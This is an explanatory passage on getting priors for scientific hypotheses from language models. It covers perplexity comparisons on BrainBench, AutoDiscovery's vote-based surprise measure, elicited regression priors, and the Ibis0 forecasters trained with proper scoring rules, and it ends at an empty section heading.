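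Models have done worse on tests without this clue, although those tests differ in other ways too. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could tell which of two real research ideas would work better on a set of benchmarks. Without special training, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than guessing. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models the setups of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology and asked them to predict the outcomes. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time, and human experts were right about 20% of the time.

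Those percentages aren't comparable with BrainBench's 81%, because many of the SciPredict questions asked for a number or a free answer. On SciPredict, the models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were, whereas the experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable without the experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. On BrainBench, the perplexity gap did distinguish correct choices from incorrect ones. This difference may be due to the readout or to SciPredict's harder questions, and nobody appears to have tried both readouts on the same experiments.

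### Probabilities that depend on reading order

The chain rule of probability allows one to build up the probability of a text in any order. For two words,

$$P(A)\,P(B\mid A)=P(B)\,P(A\mid B)$$

The same holds for a thousand tokens, so models trained forwards and backwards would give every passage the same perplexity if both had learned the true distribution of text. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved this for every fixed order in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, then tested whether it held in trained models. The study of reversed papers couldn't serve as a test because it used a different tokenizer for reversed text and left out the marker that lets a model assign a probability to the first token.

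The researchers trained 27 GPT-2 models on the neuroscience papers, using three sizes, three token orders (forward, backward and one fixed scramble), and three random starting points for each combination of size and order. The forward and backward models' perplexities had a correlation above 0.99, but the forward models' were consistently a little lower, and the difference grew with model size. The scrambled models had much higher perplexities than either. The researchers traced these differences to the models' attention, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. They found that attention favored certain positions in the text, such as neighboring tokens.

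On BrainBench, the forward and backward models again did about equally well. The scrambled models couldn't be tested because the abstracts were too short for their fixed order. The corrected experiment also did not reproduce an earlier finding that the backward models matched human experts less closely on which pairs were hard.

Each of these models still has a coherent distribution, since multiplying its predictions in its own order always gives a valid probability. But models trained on the same papers assign different probabilities to the same abstract. At most one of them can be right, so part of the probability comes from the architecture and the reading order instead of the literature. An error that affects both versions of an abstract equally cancels in the comparison. An error that differs slightly between the versions may rarely change which one gets the higher probability, but it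 can change the odds greatly.

### From a perplexity gap to odds

Perplexity hides how extreme a model's preference is, because it averages over tokens. For two texts $x$ and $y$ with the same number of tokens, the ratio of their probabilities is

$$\frac{P(x)}{P(y)}=\left(\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y)}{\mathrm{PPL}(x)}\right)^{T}$$

In the five-word example, perplexities of 3.98 and 5.25 correspond to odds of 4 to 1. Over a 200-token abstract, a much smaller gap in perplexity gives much larger odds.

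| Perplexities of the two versions | Odds for the first version | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10.0 and 10.1 | 7 to 1 | 88% |
| 10.0 and 10.2 | 52 to 1 | 98% |
| 10.0 and 10.5 | 17,000 to 1 | 99.99% |
| 10.0 and 11.0 | 190 million to 1 | more than 99.9999% |

The method diagram in *Beyond Human-Like Processing* uses perplexities of 1.459 and 2.173. Over 200 tokens, these would mean odds of about $4\times10^{34}$ to 1.

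Such odds are not credible, since the models were wrong on almost a fifth of the BrainBench pairs. One could instead use the ratio of the perplexities as the odds. Perplexities of 10.0 and 10.2 would then give odds of 1.02 to 1, or a probability of 50.5%, compared with 98% from the likelihood of the full text, but neither figure is the probability that the finding is true.

The odds are so extreme partly because they compare two exact texts. If text $x$ reports finding $F$ and text $y$ reports finding $G$,

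$$\frac{P(x)}{P(y)}=\frac{P(F)}{P(G)}\times\frac{P(x\mid F)}{P(y\mid G)}$$

The first ratio on the right is close to what a researcher wants, though it still concerns what people write and not what is true. The second compares wording. Suppose the two findings are equally probable, but an editor's changes leave ten tokens each 20% less probable than the ones they replaced. The original is then $0.8^{-10}$, or about 9, times as probable as the altered version because of wording alone. A neuroscientist who alters a finished abstract won't write quite what the authors would have written if the experiment had gone the other way, so the wording may well make the real version more probable in many pairs. This would inflate the accuracy as well as the odds.

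Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, replaced words in abstracts with synonyms to measure how much wording affects perplexity. It changed by less than half a standard deviation, which they reasonably treat as small for comparing papers. That change could still be far too large for comparing two findings, because a 5% shift in perplexity over 200 tokens changes the odds 17,000-fold.

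Their main result concerns the first ratio. Among more than two million papers published just after the models' training data ended, those on lists of the year's breakthroughs had higher perplexities on average, as did papers that a panel of scientists had nominated as surprising. All of these were real published findings. Low perplexity therefore indicates that a result is expected, and a method that always picks the expected result will do well on a typical issue of a journal and badly on papers that overturn accepted views. A prior should give surprising results low probabilities, but if the odds against them were millions to one, no practical experiment could provide enough evidence to make a surprising but true theory probable.

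One could calibrate the perplexity gaps on pairs whose answers are known. Luo and colleagues fitted logistic curves relating each model's gaps to whether its choice was right, and found a clear positive slope for all 15 models, including the tuned ones. Such a curve could replace odds of 17,000 to 1 with something like 9 to 1. But it would apply only to pairs like those in BrainBench, where one version is real and the other is a light edit of it, and not to rival theories of depression, which aren't edits of one abstract. Later experiments ask for stated probabilities for biological hypotheses, which at least avoids comparing whole abstracts.

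A more modest use of the method considers only which version the model picks and ignores the size of the gap. If a model is right 81% of the time, its choice gives a likelihood ratio of about 4.3 to 1 in favor of that version. If a base model scores 82% and its chat version 79%, the ratios are 4.6 and 3.8 to 1, so the difference between checkpoints hardly matters here. A neuroscientist who had put the odds of a result at 1 to 4 would move to roughly even odds if the model picked it. This assumes that the model's errors are independent of the neuroscientist's. The low correlation between what models and experts found difficult, 0.15 across the 200 pairs, makes that assumption more plausible.

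## AutoDiscovery and other ways of asking a chat model for a prior

The simplest way to get a prior from a language model is to ask a chat model for its opinion, and several research systems do this. Some ask repeatedly whether a hypothesis is true and count the yes-or-no answers, while others ask for a number and a margin of error. These studies mostly used closed models, and none included a base checkpoint in its main experiments. Their results show how good the priors from instruction-tuned models are, but not whether base models would give better ones.

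### How AutoDiscovery measures surprise

AutoDiscovery is an automated research system that receives a dataset but no research question, and searches the data for surprising findings. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, count a finding as surprising if it moves the model's belief in a hypothesis from one side of 50% to the other. The system works in a loop:

1. The model proposes an experiment on the data and a hypothesis about its result.
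2. The system asks the model $n$ times whether the hypothesis is true.
3. The model writes code for the experiment, the system runs it, and the model summarizes the output.
4. The system asks another $n$ times, with the results now in the prompt.
5. The change in the answers helps to decide which hypothesis to explore next.

If $k$ of the first $n$ answers are "yes", the prior is the distribution $\mathrm{Beta}(1+k,\,1+n-k)$. A Beta distribution describes uncertainty about a probability. $\mathrm{Beta}(a,b)$ has a mean of $a/(a+b)$, and it gets narrower as $a+b$ grows. If $k'$ of the second $n$ answers are "yes", the system adds them to the first set, and the posterior is

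$$\mathrm{Beta}\bigl(1+k+k',\;1+(n-k)+(n-k')\bigr)$$

For example, 24 yes votes out of 30 before the experiment and 3 out of 30 afterwards give a prior mean of 25/32, or 0.78, and a posterior mean of 28/62, or 0.45. The mean crosses 0.5, so the finding counts as a surprise. The size of the surprise is the KL divergence between the prior and posterior distributions.

Each hypothesis can lead to follow-up hypotheses, so the search forms a tree. To choose where to go next, the system gives each hypothesis $H$ the score

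$$\frac{\text{surprises found in the branch starting at } H}{N(H)}+C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(H_{\text{parent}})}{N(H)}}$$

where $N$ counts visits. The first term favors branches that have already produced surprises, and the second favors branches the system has rarely visited.

Agarwal and colleagues mainly used GPT-4o, with 30 votes per round at a temperature of 0.7. They repeated the experiments with o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, using 8 votes. On 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, AutoDiscovery found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods with the same budget of 500 hypotheses. All the methods measured belief in the same way, so this result compares the search methods without testing the quality of the priors.

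To compare the model's judgments with human ones, three people with advanced degrees in technical fields rated their belief in each of more than 500 hypotheses from four datasets. Of the findings that surprised the model, as measured by the change in its belief from before to after the experiment, 67% also surprised people. The share was only 11% when the researchers guided the search by asking the model directly whether a finding was surprising, 15% when they asked whether it was interesting, and 21% when they asked whether it was useful.

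The comparison tests only which side of 50% a belief is on, so priors of 0.55 and 0.97 both count as believing the hypothesis. A model also scores better when it shares people's mistakes, which is useful for finding results that will surprise people but not for estimating what is true.

### What a collapsed prior does to the calculation

Tuned models tend to repeat their most likely answer instead of sampling, as GPT-4o did in the 70/30 test. If a model's belief in a hypothesis is 0.7 but it answers "yes" 30 times out of 30, the prior mean is 31/32, or 0.97.

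Suppose an experiment gives a result that is ten times as likely if the hypothesis is false as if it is true. With a prior of 0.7, the odds fall from 7:3 to 0.7:3, and the probability should be 0.19. With a prior of 31/32, the odds fall from 31:1 to 3.1:1, which leaves the probability at 0.76, so the researcher still believes a hypothesis that the evidence has made improbable.

| How a model with a belief of 0.7 answers | Yes votes out of 30 | Prior mean | After the evidence |
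|---|---|---|---|
| States its belief exactly | none needed | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Samples properly, at temperature 0.7 | about 23 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| "Yes" every time | 30 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| "Maybe true" every time, scored 0.75 | equivalent to 22.5 | 0.73 | 0.22 |

More votes make the error worse, because the strength of a collapsed prior depends on how many times the researcher asked rather than on the information in the model. With 8 unanimous votes, the evidence lowers the mean from 0.90 to 0.47. With 200, it lowers the mean only from 0.995 to 0.95.

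In a February 2026 update, Agarwal and colleagues acknowledged that yes-or-no votes overstate a moderate belief such as 0.75. They replaced the votes with five possible answers from "definitely false" to "definitely true", scored from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. As the last row of the table shows, giving the same answer repeatedly then distorts the estimate little, because each answer states the model's degree of belief and is no longer a sample from it. The model can also give no answer, which leaves a wider distribution when it has no relevant information.

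The new scale is still coarse. Thirty answers of "definitely true" give 0.97, as before, and 30 answers of "definitely false" give a mean of 1/32, which is about 31 times too high for a theory whose prior should be one in a thousand.

### Adding votes is not the same as weighing evidence

The earlier calculation, with a result ten times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, used Bayes' rule in its ordinary form. AutoDiscovery never estimates that ratio. It adds the second set of votes to the first, so by default every experiment, from a weak correlation to a decisive test, carries the same weight as the prior. If all 30 votes before the experiment are "yes" and all 30 afterwards are "no", the posterior mean is 31/62, or 0.5, which is the lowest any result can bring it from that prior. The February update lets researchers give the evidence more weight, and doubling the weight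 lowers this limit to 0.34.

To support updating the prior explicitly, Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the hypothesis that health strongly predicts lifespan. Its prior was 0.96. After they showed it 25 facts in favor and 25 against, its belief dropped to 0.51, as if it had no prior. Combining its votes from before and after it saw the facts gave 0.74. They say instruction tuning probably caused the model to neglect its prior, but they had no base model to compare it with. Sorensen and colleagues suspected the opposite problem, that tuned models have priors too strong for a few examples to override.

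The experiment is a good argument against letting the model control the prior once it has seen the evidence. It is a weaker argument for adding votes, because 0.74 is just about halfway between 0.96 and 0.51. If the facts on each side were equally strong, they would cancel out, and under Bayes' rule the probability of a true-or-false hypothesis would stay at 0.96.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) also supports doing the update outside the model. Models that answered without reasoning did not update accurately in either of its two test environments and could not reliably compute even simple posteriors.

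### Discoveries that only look new

AutoDiscovery originally elicited each prior without giving the model the search's earlier findings. Suppose the search has just found that people with more schooling save more. That result should raise the probability that graduates save more than non-graduates, but a model that hasn't been given it may still assign a low prior. The system then counts the second finding as another surprise and uses more of its budget to test nearby hypotheses.

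Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, measured how often this happens. They used GPT-5-mini to judge hypotheses from five datasets and counted a surprise whenever its belief shifted by at least 0.3. Then they asked for each prior again, showing the model the 25 most similar hypotheses the system had already tested, with the resulting beliefs. The average number of surprises in a run of 200 experiments fell from 85 to 53, a net drop of about 37.5%. The extra information removed 53.5% of the original surprises but created new ones equal to 16% of the original number, probably because some earlier results were misleading.

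Showing the model all the earlier results removed slightly fewer surprises than showing it the 25 most similar ones, and in longer runs it used over eight times as many tokens. Experts in neuroscience and social science judged a sample of hypotheses alongside related earlier findings. They agreed that those findings were informative about 13 of 44 supposed surprises in neuroscience (29.5%) and 8 of 32 in social science (25%). These shares are lower than the model's, but the problem is clearly not limited to GPT-5-mini.

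Changing only the search's reward to the corrected measure of surprise yielded almost the same number of real surprises as before. The researchers therefore changed how the system picks hypotheses. It now skips a candidate if earlier results have already moved the model's belief in it by more than 0.2, prefers candidates unlike those it has tested, and removes near-duplicates during the search. These changes produced 30.6% more surprises under the corrected measure, or about 41 more per run of 500 experiments. Roughly half the gain came from removing duplicates. The same model and kind of prompt supplied both the filter and the final score, so human judges might see a smaller improvement.

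This remedy updates the prior between experiments, as Bayes' rule requires, but it can't correct a bad initial prior. It also relies on the tuned model to combine its own knowledge with the earlier results, which GPT-4o did badly in the test on health and lifespan.

### Iterated learning

Psychologists can infer people's priors without asking for them directly. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied one such method to GPT-4. In one task, they told the model the age of a random man and asked it to predict his total lifespan. They drew the next man's age at random between 1 and that prediction, asked again, and continued for 12 rounds. They ran 100 such chains at temperature 1 and treated the final predictions as samples from GPT-4's prior over lifespans.

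The method works if each prediction $h$ is a random draw from the posterior given the data $d$, and each new piece of data is a random draw given the prediction. Suppose the predictions in one round already follow the prior $p(h)$. In the next round they follow

$$\sum_d p(h'\mid d)\sum_h p(d\mid h)\,p(h)=\sum_d p(h'\mid d)\,p(d)=p(h')$$

which is the prior again. Chains that start elsewhere drift towards it under fairly general conditions.

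But a tuned model may not draw its predictions at random. If GPT-4 predicted 78 for every man under 60, most answers in the chains would be 78, even if its real prior was wide. Base models should suit the method better because their samples match the right distribution more closely, at least when that distribution is fairly even. Zhu and Griffiths tested only the chat version of GPT-4.

For six everyday quantities, including film lengths and baking times, the most common values in GPT-4's priors matched those in human priors from earlier studies. People overestimate how long pharaohs reigned, and GPT-4's prior was more realistic. In a task about proteins that switch genes on, the recovered prior predicted GPT-4's other judgments barely better than a uniform prior did, with a correlation of 0.86 against 0.85. For proteins that switch genes off, the correlations were 0.79 with the recovered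 prior and 0.72 with the uniform one.

The result for coins is harder to believe. GPT-4 saw ten flips and estimated how many heads would come up in another hundred. It then saw ten new flips from a coin with that bias, and the process repeated to form a chain. Its supposed prior had most of its mass near 0 and 1, although almost all real coins are close to fair. Zhu and Griffiths note that human chains show a similar pattern. But a model that just predicted the share of heads it had last seen would also drift to the extremes, because once all ten flips matched, it would predict that side forever. I estimate that about half of such chains would be stuck within 12 rounds, so the pattern may reflect the procedure more than anyone's beliefs.

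Zhu and Griffiths also applied the method to future events that have an earlier stage. They gave GPT-4 a year for human-level AI, asked when superhuman AI would follow, and drew the next starting year at random between 2024 and the answer. The median was 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a Mars colony. These figures depend not only on GPT-4's answers but also on the assumption that the first stage is equally likely to fall in any year before the second. To apply the method to a theory that is either true or false, a researcher would also need a realistic way to generate data for each case, which is often the hardest step.

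### Priors for the size of an effect

Scientists often want to know how large an effect is, as well as whether it exists. In a regression, each coefficient measures how much the outcome changes with one feature when the others stay fixed. A Bayesian regression needs a prior for every coefficient, usually a normal distribution. The center of the prior is the expected effect, and its width determines how easily the data can move the estimate away from that center.

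In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a small ChatGPT model for prior distributions for two datasets, one on risk factors for heart disease and the other on the strength of concrete. They asked each model for a moderately informative set of priors and a wider, weakly informative set, with a justification for every number and a confidence level for each set.

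The models' moderately informative priors had the right direction for the effects, for example that men have a higher risk of heart disease and that extra water weakens concrete. The widths of the priors were less reliable. The table gives the average KL divergence between each set of priors and the estimates from the data. Lower values are better, and the divergence is large when a prior gives little probability to values the data support.

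| | Heart disease, moderate | Heart disease, weak | Concrete, moderate | Concrete, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 2.15 | 1.07 | 1.67 | 2.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.04 | 1.55 | 1.09 | 2.37 |
| ChatGPT | 2.38 | 4.19 | 22.50 | 3.73 |

On the heart disease dataset, all three models put 60% or 65% of their confidence in the moderate set, but the weak set was better for Claude and Gemini. Many of the moderate priors were too narrow, while ChatGPT's weak priors were so wide that they contained almost no information. None of the priors improved predictions significantly, which is unsurprising because both datasets were large enough to outweigh them.

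Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), in *AutoElicit*, tested priors elicited from language models on tasks with little data. They wrote 100 versions of each request, asked for a center and a width for every coefficient, and combined the 100 answers into one distribution. The main experiments used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on one artificial and five medical tasks. On every task and at every sample size, at least one model's prior beat a standard prior centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1.

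The most persuasive test used private records on urinary infections in people with dementia, which the models could not have memorized. With an elicited prior, the regression needed about 15 labeled cases to match the best accuracy of the standard prior, and it reached that accuracy 220 days earlier in the study. But the best language model varied from task to task, and some only matched the standard prior or did worse. A researcher with few labeled cases has little basis for choosing between the models.

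In one of the artificial tests, GPT-3.5 gave a narrow prior for a coefficient it had no information about. The outcome was $2x_1-x_2+x_3$, but Capstick and colleagues told the model only that the outcome was a linear function of three unnamed features. The model typically centered the first coefficient on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.12, which puts the true value of 2 more than twelve standard deviations away. Rewording the request 100 times didn't reveal the error, because the answers were all similar.

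Capstick and colleagues also estimated the prior that GPT-3.5 seemed to use when it made predictions directly. On all five medical tasks, this prior differed from the one the model stated, and it was often centered near zero. A model's "prior" therefore depends on what the model is asked to do.

### When elicited priors help

Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, compared elicited priors with stronger alternatives to the standard prior. Like the standard prior, some of these are centered on zero, but they use the data to choose their width. On a diabetes dataset that Capstick and colleagues had also used, with 20 training cases, Claude Opus 4.7's prior reduced prediction error by 13% compared with the standard prior but by less than 1% compared with the best alternative, so most of the apparent benefit was available without asking the model.

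The audit used Claude Opus 4.7 for five of its six main benchmarks and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for everything else. To rule out memorization, Zou and Liu collected 1,434 New York home sales from May and June 2026. With 20 training cases, Gemini's prior reduced the error by 5.8% compared with the best alternative, but the advantage was gone by 100 cases. They also tested 18 outside datasets chosen by a fixed rule. The elicited prior clearly helped on six, by 1.7% to 7.4%, made little difference on eight, and hurt on four, by 8.8% to 57%. Two of those four contained artificial data whose descriptions did not match how the data was generated.

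Both models depended on the names of the features. When Zou and Liu hid the names, Claude returned the standard prior every time and Gemini gave centers at or near zero. Both responses were more sensible than GPT-3.5's. In three tests based on scientific and economic formulas that the prompt did not state, Gemini got the sign of every active coefficient right and correctly gave zero to irrelevant features, but the sizes were inaccurate. Riegler and colleagues also found good directions and poor sizes.

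Asking repeatedly did not improve the sizes. The errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rewordings and companies, and an average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one. If each answer has an error with standard deviation $s$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of $K$ answers has an error with standard deviation

$$s\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}}$$

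With $\rho=0.95$ and $K=20$, this is $0.98s$. A researcher who assumed the answers were independent would expect $0.22s$ and make the prior more than four times too narrow. AutoElicit limits this error by mixing the answers, which keeps the combined prior at least as wide as a typical single prior. AutoDiscovery's Beta formula, however, treats its 30 votes as independent.

Much of the shared error arises because the models give each feature's relationship to the outcome on its own, whereas a regression coefficient measures that relationship with the other features held fixed. Since models from two companies make the same mistake, it may come from the pretraining text they share rather than from one company's tuning. Only a test with base checkpoints could distinguish these explanations.

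The stated margins of error were also unreliable. Intervals that should have contained 95% of the true coefficients contained anywhere from 10% to 100%. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found that models were consistently overconfident, and no model's 95% intervals contained the truth more than 44% of the time. The intervals typically had to be made two to five times wider to reach 95% coverage, and working out how much to widen them took at least 15 known answers for each model and subject. Extra reasoning did not reliably help.

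Zou and Liu recommend taking the center of each prior from the model, but not the width. Estimating the width from the data cut the harm from a deliberately mismatched prior to about a quarter of its original size. A mixture that shifts weight away from the model's prior when that prior fits the data badly was safer still, and on the outside datasets its error was never more than 7.5% above that of the best choice. Both safeguards need some data to check the prior against, so a scientist can use them in a regression with 20 cases but not when choosing the first experiment on a new theory.

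## Ibis0 and training on the outcomes of experiments

Instead of using a base model or an ordinary tuned one, a laboratory with records of thousands of finished experiments can train a model to forecast results, scoring each forecast against what happened. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) did this for biology in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* Their Ibis0 models gave much better calibrated probabilities than two leading closed models, but the gain in ranking did not carry over to kinds of experiment missing from the training data.

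### Why a proper score rewards honesty

Training of this kind needs a score that a forecaster can't improve by exaggerating. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if stating one's honest probability gives a better expected score than stating any other number. Suppose a forecaster believes that a hypothesis has probability $q$ of being true and states the probability $p$. The expected Brier penalty is

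$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The second term doesn't depend on $p$, and the first is zero only when $p=q$. With $q=0.7$, the honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.21. Stating 0.9 raises it to 0.25, and stating 1 raises it to 0.30.

A penalty equal to the absolute difference between forecast and outcome isn't strictly proper. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 receives an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1, so exaggerating lowers the penalty. The $-\log p$ penalty used in pretraining is also strictly proper, but it scores predictions of the next token of a text, whereas training on finished experiments applies a proper score to predictions of the results themselves.

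A single experiment can't reveal the right probability for a hypothesis, so training has to find it by averaging over many results. For one version of Ibis0, the researchers had the model write eight probabilities for the same hypothesis, scored each against the result, and made the better-than-average answers more likely. This favors the highest probability when the result supports the hypothesis and the lowest when it doesn't. Over many hypotheses that the model can't tell apart, the two effects balance when the model's probability equals the share of those hypotheses that turn out to be supported.

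### Hypotheses with hidden results

Igoe and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Edison Scientific, built a benchmark called EDB-Bio from three public collections of results.

| Collection | Typical hypothesis | What counts as support |
|---|---|---|
| Tahoe-100M, drug tests on cancer cells | A drug raises the activity of a gene in a given cell line | A statistically significant change in the stated direction, above a minimum size |
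| DepMap, CRISPR screens that switch off genes | A given cell line needs a certain gene to grow | Switching off the gene slows growth past a set threshold |
| GWAS Catalog, genetic associations | A genetic variant raises a trait such as cholesterol | A very strong association ($p<5\times10^{-8}$) in the stated direction |

Each hypothesis concerns one real measurement. The researchers hide that measurement and give the model up to 16 other results, and the model outputs the probability that the hidden result supports the hypothesis. For example, one hypothesis is that encorafenib, a melanoma drug, raises the activity of the gene LINC00342 in the cell line SNU-1. Among the six results shown to the model, the drug lowers the gene's activity in a lung cell line and raises it by a similar amount in a skin cell line. The hidden result supported the hypothesis.

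The benchmark has 96,000 training hypotheses, 32,000 from each of three collections, and 6,000 test hypotheses, 2,000 from each. By design, half are supported. For most of the rest, the experiment found no clear effect rather than contradicting the hypothesis. The probability is therefore about whether one measurement will pass a threshold, a much narrower question than whether a theory is true.

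### Good rankings, poor probabilities

The researchers trained three versions of Ibis0 from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model. Two write a probability, one of them after reasoning, and were trained with the Brier score. The third, the classifier, outputs a single number instead of text and was trained with the $-\log p$ penalty on the result. The table shows averages over the three collections. Its calibration error is a smoothed variant of ECE, and its last column gives the Brier score after a correction described below.

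| Model | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.310 | 0.661 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 0.297 | 0.270 | 0.704 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.260 | 0.737 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.239 | 0.752 | 0.200 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.032 | 0.773 | 0.192 |
| Ibis0, reasoning | 0.207 | 0.033 | 0.733 | 0.206 |
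| Ibis0 classifier | 0.177 | 0.066 | 0.820 | 0.171 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

Claude Opus 5 had an AUROC of 0.752, which means it gave a supported hypothesis a higher probability than an unsupported one about three times in four. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both had worse Brier scores than a forecaster who always answers 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities. A model that gave 0.2 to every supported hypothesis and 0.05 to every unsupported one would have a perfect AUROC of 1 but a Brier score of 0.32.

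The closed models made a milder form of this error. Igoe and colleagues call them underconfident, because hypotheses were supported more often than the stated probabilities implied. A likely reason is that the researchers balanced the test set between true and false hypotheses but didn't mention this in the standard prompt. In the raw data, only about 9% of the Tahoe measurements show a significant change, and cells depend on the gene in 9.7% of the DepMap pairs. If a model assumes that 10% of hypotheses are true and the real share is 50%, its odds are nine times too low. A stated 0.10 should then be 0.50, and a stated 0.25 should be 0.75.

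The genetic collection fits this explanation. Its source mostly lists positive findings, and Claude Opus 5 had a calibration error of 0.079 there, compared with 0.332 on Tahoe and 0.307 on DepMap. The genetic collection was also the only one on which either closed model beat the constant forecast. But the wrong share can't be the whole explanation, because telling the models to start from a prior of 0.5 improved calibration only modestly and made the rankings worse.

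The same arithmetic limits the use of Ibis0. A biologist who tests unselected gene and cell-line pairs, with about 10% of the hypotheses true, would have to divide Ibis0's odds by nine, which turns a forecast of 0.8 into 0.31. The closed models' low forecasts could be more accurate in that setting.

### How much of the gain was knowledge

Simple rescaling achieved much of what training did. *Platt scaling* multiplies a forecast's log-odds by one constant and adds another, both fitted to hypotheses whose results are known. It lowered Claude Opus 5's Brier score from 0.277 to 0.200, about three quarters of the way to the classifier's 0.177. It also brought the closed models' calibration error down to about Ibis0's level. However, rescaling hardly changes how a model ranks hypotheses, and the classifier still had the best AUROC by a clear margin. Rescaling also requires known results from the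 same kind of experiment.

A comparison on Tahoe suggests that much of the trained model's skill didn't require knowledge of biology. Igoe and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the numbers in the evidence, such as effect sizes and p-values, without the names of the drugs, genes or cells. It had a Brier score of 0.221, compared with 0.206 for the Ibis0 classifier. A constant forecast scores 0.25, so the conventional model achieved about two thirds of the classifier's improvement over that baseline using the numbers alone. Being able to interpret p-values is useful once results start to arrive, but it doesn't help a model estimate a prior before then.

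### Forecasts with no evidence shown

The researchers also asked the model for its prior, a forecast with no evidence shown, on 256 test hypotheses from each collection. They then asked for a new forecast after each of 16 results.

On genetic associations, the Ibis0 classifier gave the correct verdict an average probability of 0.729 before it saw any results, and seeing all 16 results raised that average by only 0.050. On DepMap, the average started near 0.5 and rose by 0.181. The classifier therefore had a useful prior for hypotheses about genetic associations but almost none for the DepMap hypotheses.

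The strong genetic prior may not reflect much scientific judgement. People tend to inherit neighboring variants together, so two of them often show the same association with a trait. A model that has seen one association in training can guess the other, and Igoe and colleagues attribute the strong prior to this. Also, 53% of the genetic test results had appeared in the training data as evidence for another hypothesis, compared with 10% for DepMap and 0.6% for Tahoe. Removing these cases changed the main scores little. However, those scores use forecasts made after the model has seen at least two results, and a remembered answer would matter most when it has seen none.

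The weak DepMap prior is partly due to the benchmark's design. The researchers left out genes that nearly every cell line needs and genes that a line doesn't use at all, because the answers would be trivial. They also excluded textbook genetic associations. Background knowledge would help most with these excluded hypotheses, so a model could have good priors over biology in general and still have poor ones on this benchmark.

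Every training example for the Ibis0 models showed between 2 and 16 results, so the proper score was never applied directly to their priors, the forecasts they make without evidence. Igoe and colleagues also summarize these forecasts by the average probability given to the correct verdict, a linear score that rewards exaggeration. A calibrated forecaster who always gives the likelier verdict a probability of 0.7 averages 0.58 on this score, but could average 0.7 by claiming certainty. The classifier's 0.729 therefore shows that its priors on the genetic hypotheses were informative, but not that they were well calibrated.

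### Overreaction to evidence

Every model changed its probabilities too much in response to new results. The researchers compared each change in a model's odds with the change in how often such hypotheses were supported, and summarized the comparison as a slope on the log-odds scale. A slope of 1 is correct, and a lower slope means the model overreacted.

| Model | Slope | Justified change when the model multiplies its odds by 10 |
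|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.13 | 1.3 times |
| Ibis0 classifier | 0.41 | 2.6 times |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.89 | 7.8 times |

The two closed models fell between the extremes. Random variation between a model's written answers also lowers the slope, so the figures somewhat exaggerate overreaction for every model except the classifier, which always gives the same number for the same input. The version of Ibis0 with a slope of 0.89 left its probability unchanged after 68% of the results, and the slope covers only the other 32%.

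The classifier had the best Brier score, but its updates were not consistent with Bayes' rule. When the researchers showed it a supporting result together with an equal and opposite one, its odds differed by a factor of about 2.6 from the odds implied by its responses to each result alone. The factor was about 1.2 for the Ibis0 versions that write a probability and 1.06 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifier also gave about 26% higher odds when a strong supporting result came first in the list than when it came later. A researcher who wants to add evidence one result at a time would do better with one of the versions that write a probability.

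### Choosing the next experiment

Igoe and colleagues then used Ibis0 to choose experiments. They gave it a hypothesis and 16 experiments with hidden results, and it had to pick which result to reveal. The method measures uncertainty by entropy, which for a probability $p$ is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

For each candidate experiment, a second trained model generates one supportive and one unsupportive hypothetical result. Ibis0 estimates how its probability would change in each case, and the system picks the experiment with the largest expected fall in entropy. Entropy is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and 0 at certainty.

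The first experiment chosen this way reduced entropy by 0.155 bits on average. Asking a model directly which experiment to run reduced it by at most 0.062 bits for any model tested, and choosing at random reduced it by 0.023. These reductions would move a probability of 0.5 to about 0.73, 0.65 and 0.59, respectively.

The comparison favors Ibis0, because the classifier's own probabilities were used to measure how much information every method gained. The method also needed 30% to 40% fewer experiments than random choice to reach the same probability for the correct verdict, but by that measure it was only slightly better than asking Claude Opus 5 to choose experiments. When asked directly, Ibis0 chose no better than the other models. The advantage came from combining its probabilities with an explicit calculation, and nobody ran that calculation with a closed model's probabilities.

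The system picks its first experiment before it has any results, so that choice depends directly on the prior. If the prior is too close to 0 or 1, almost every experiment looks uninformative.

### A new kind of experiment

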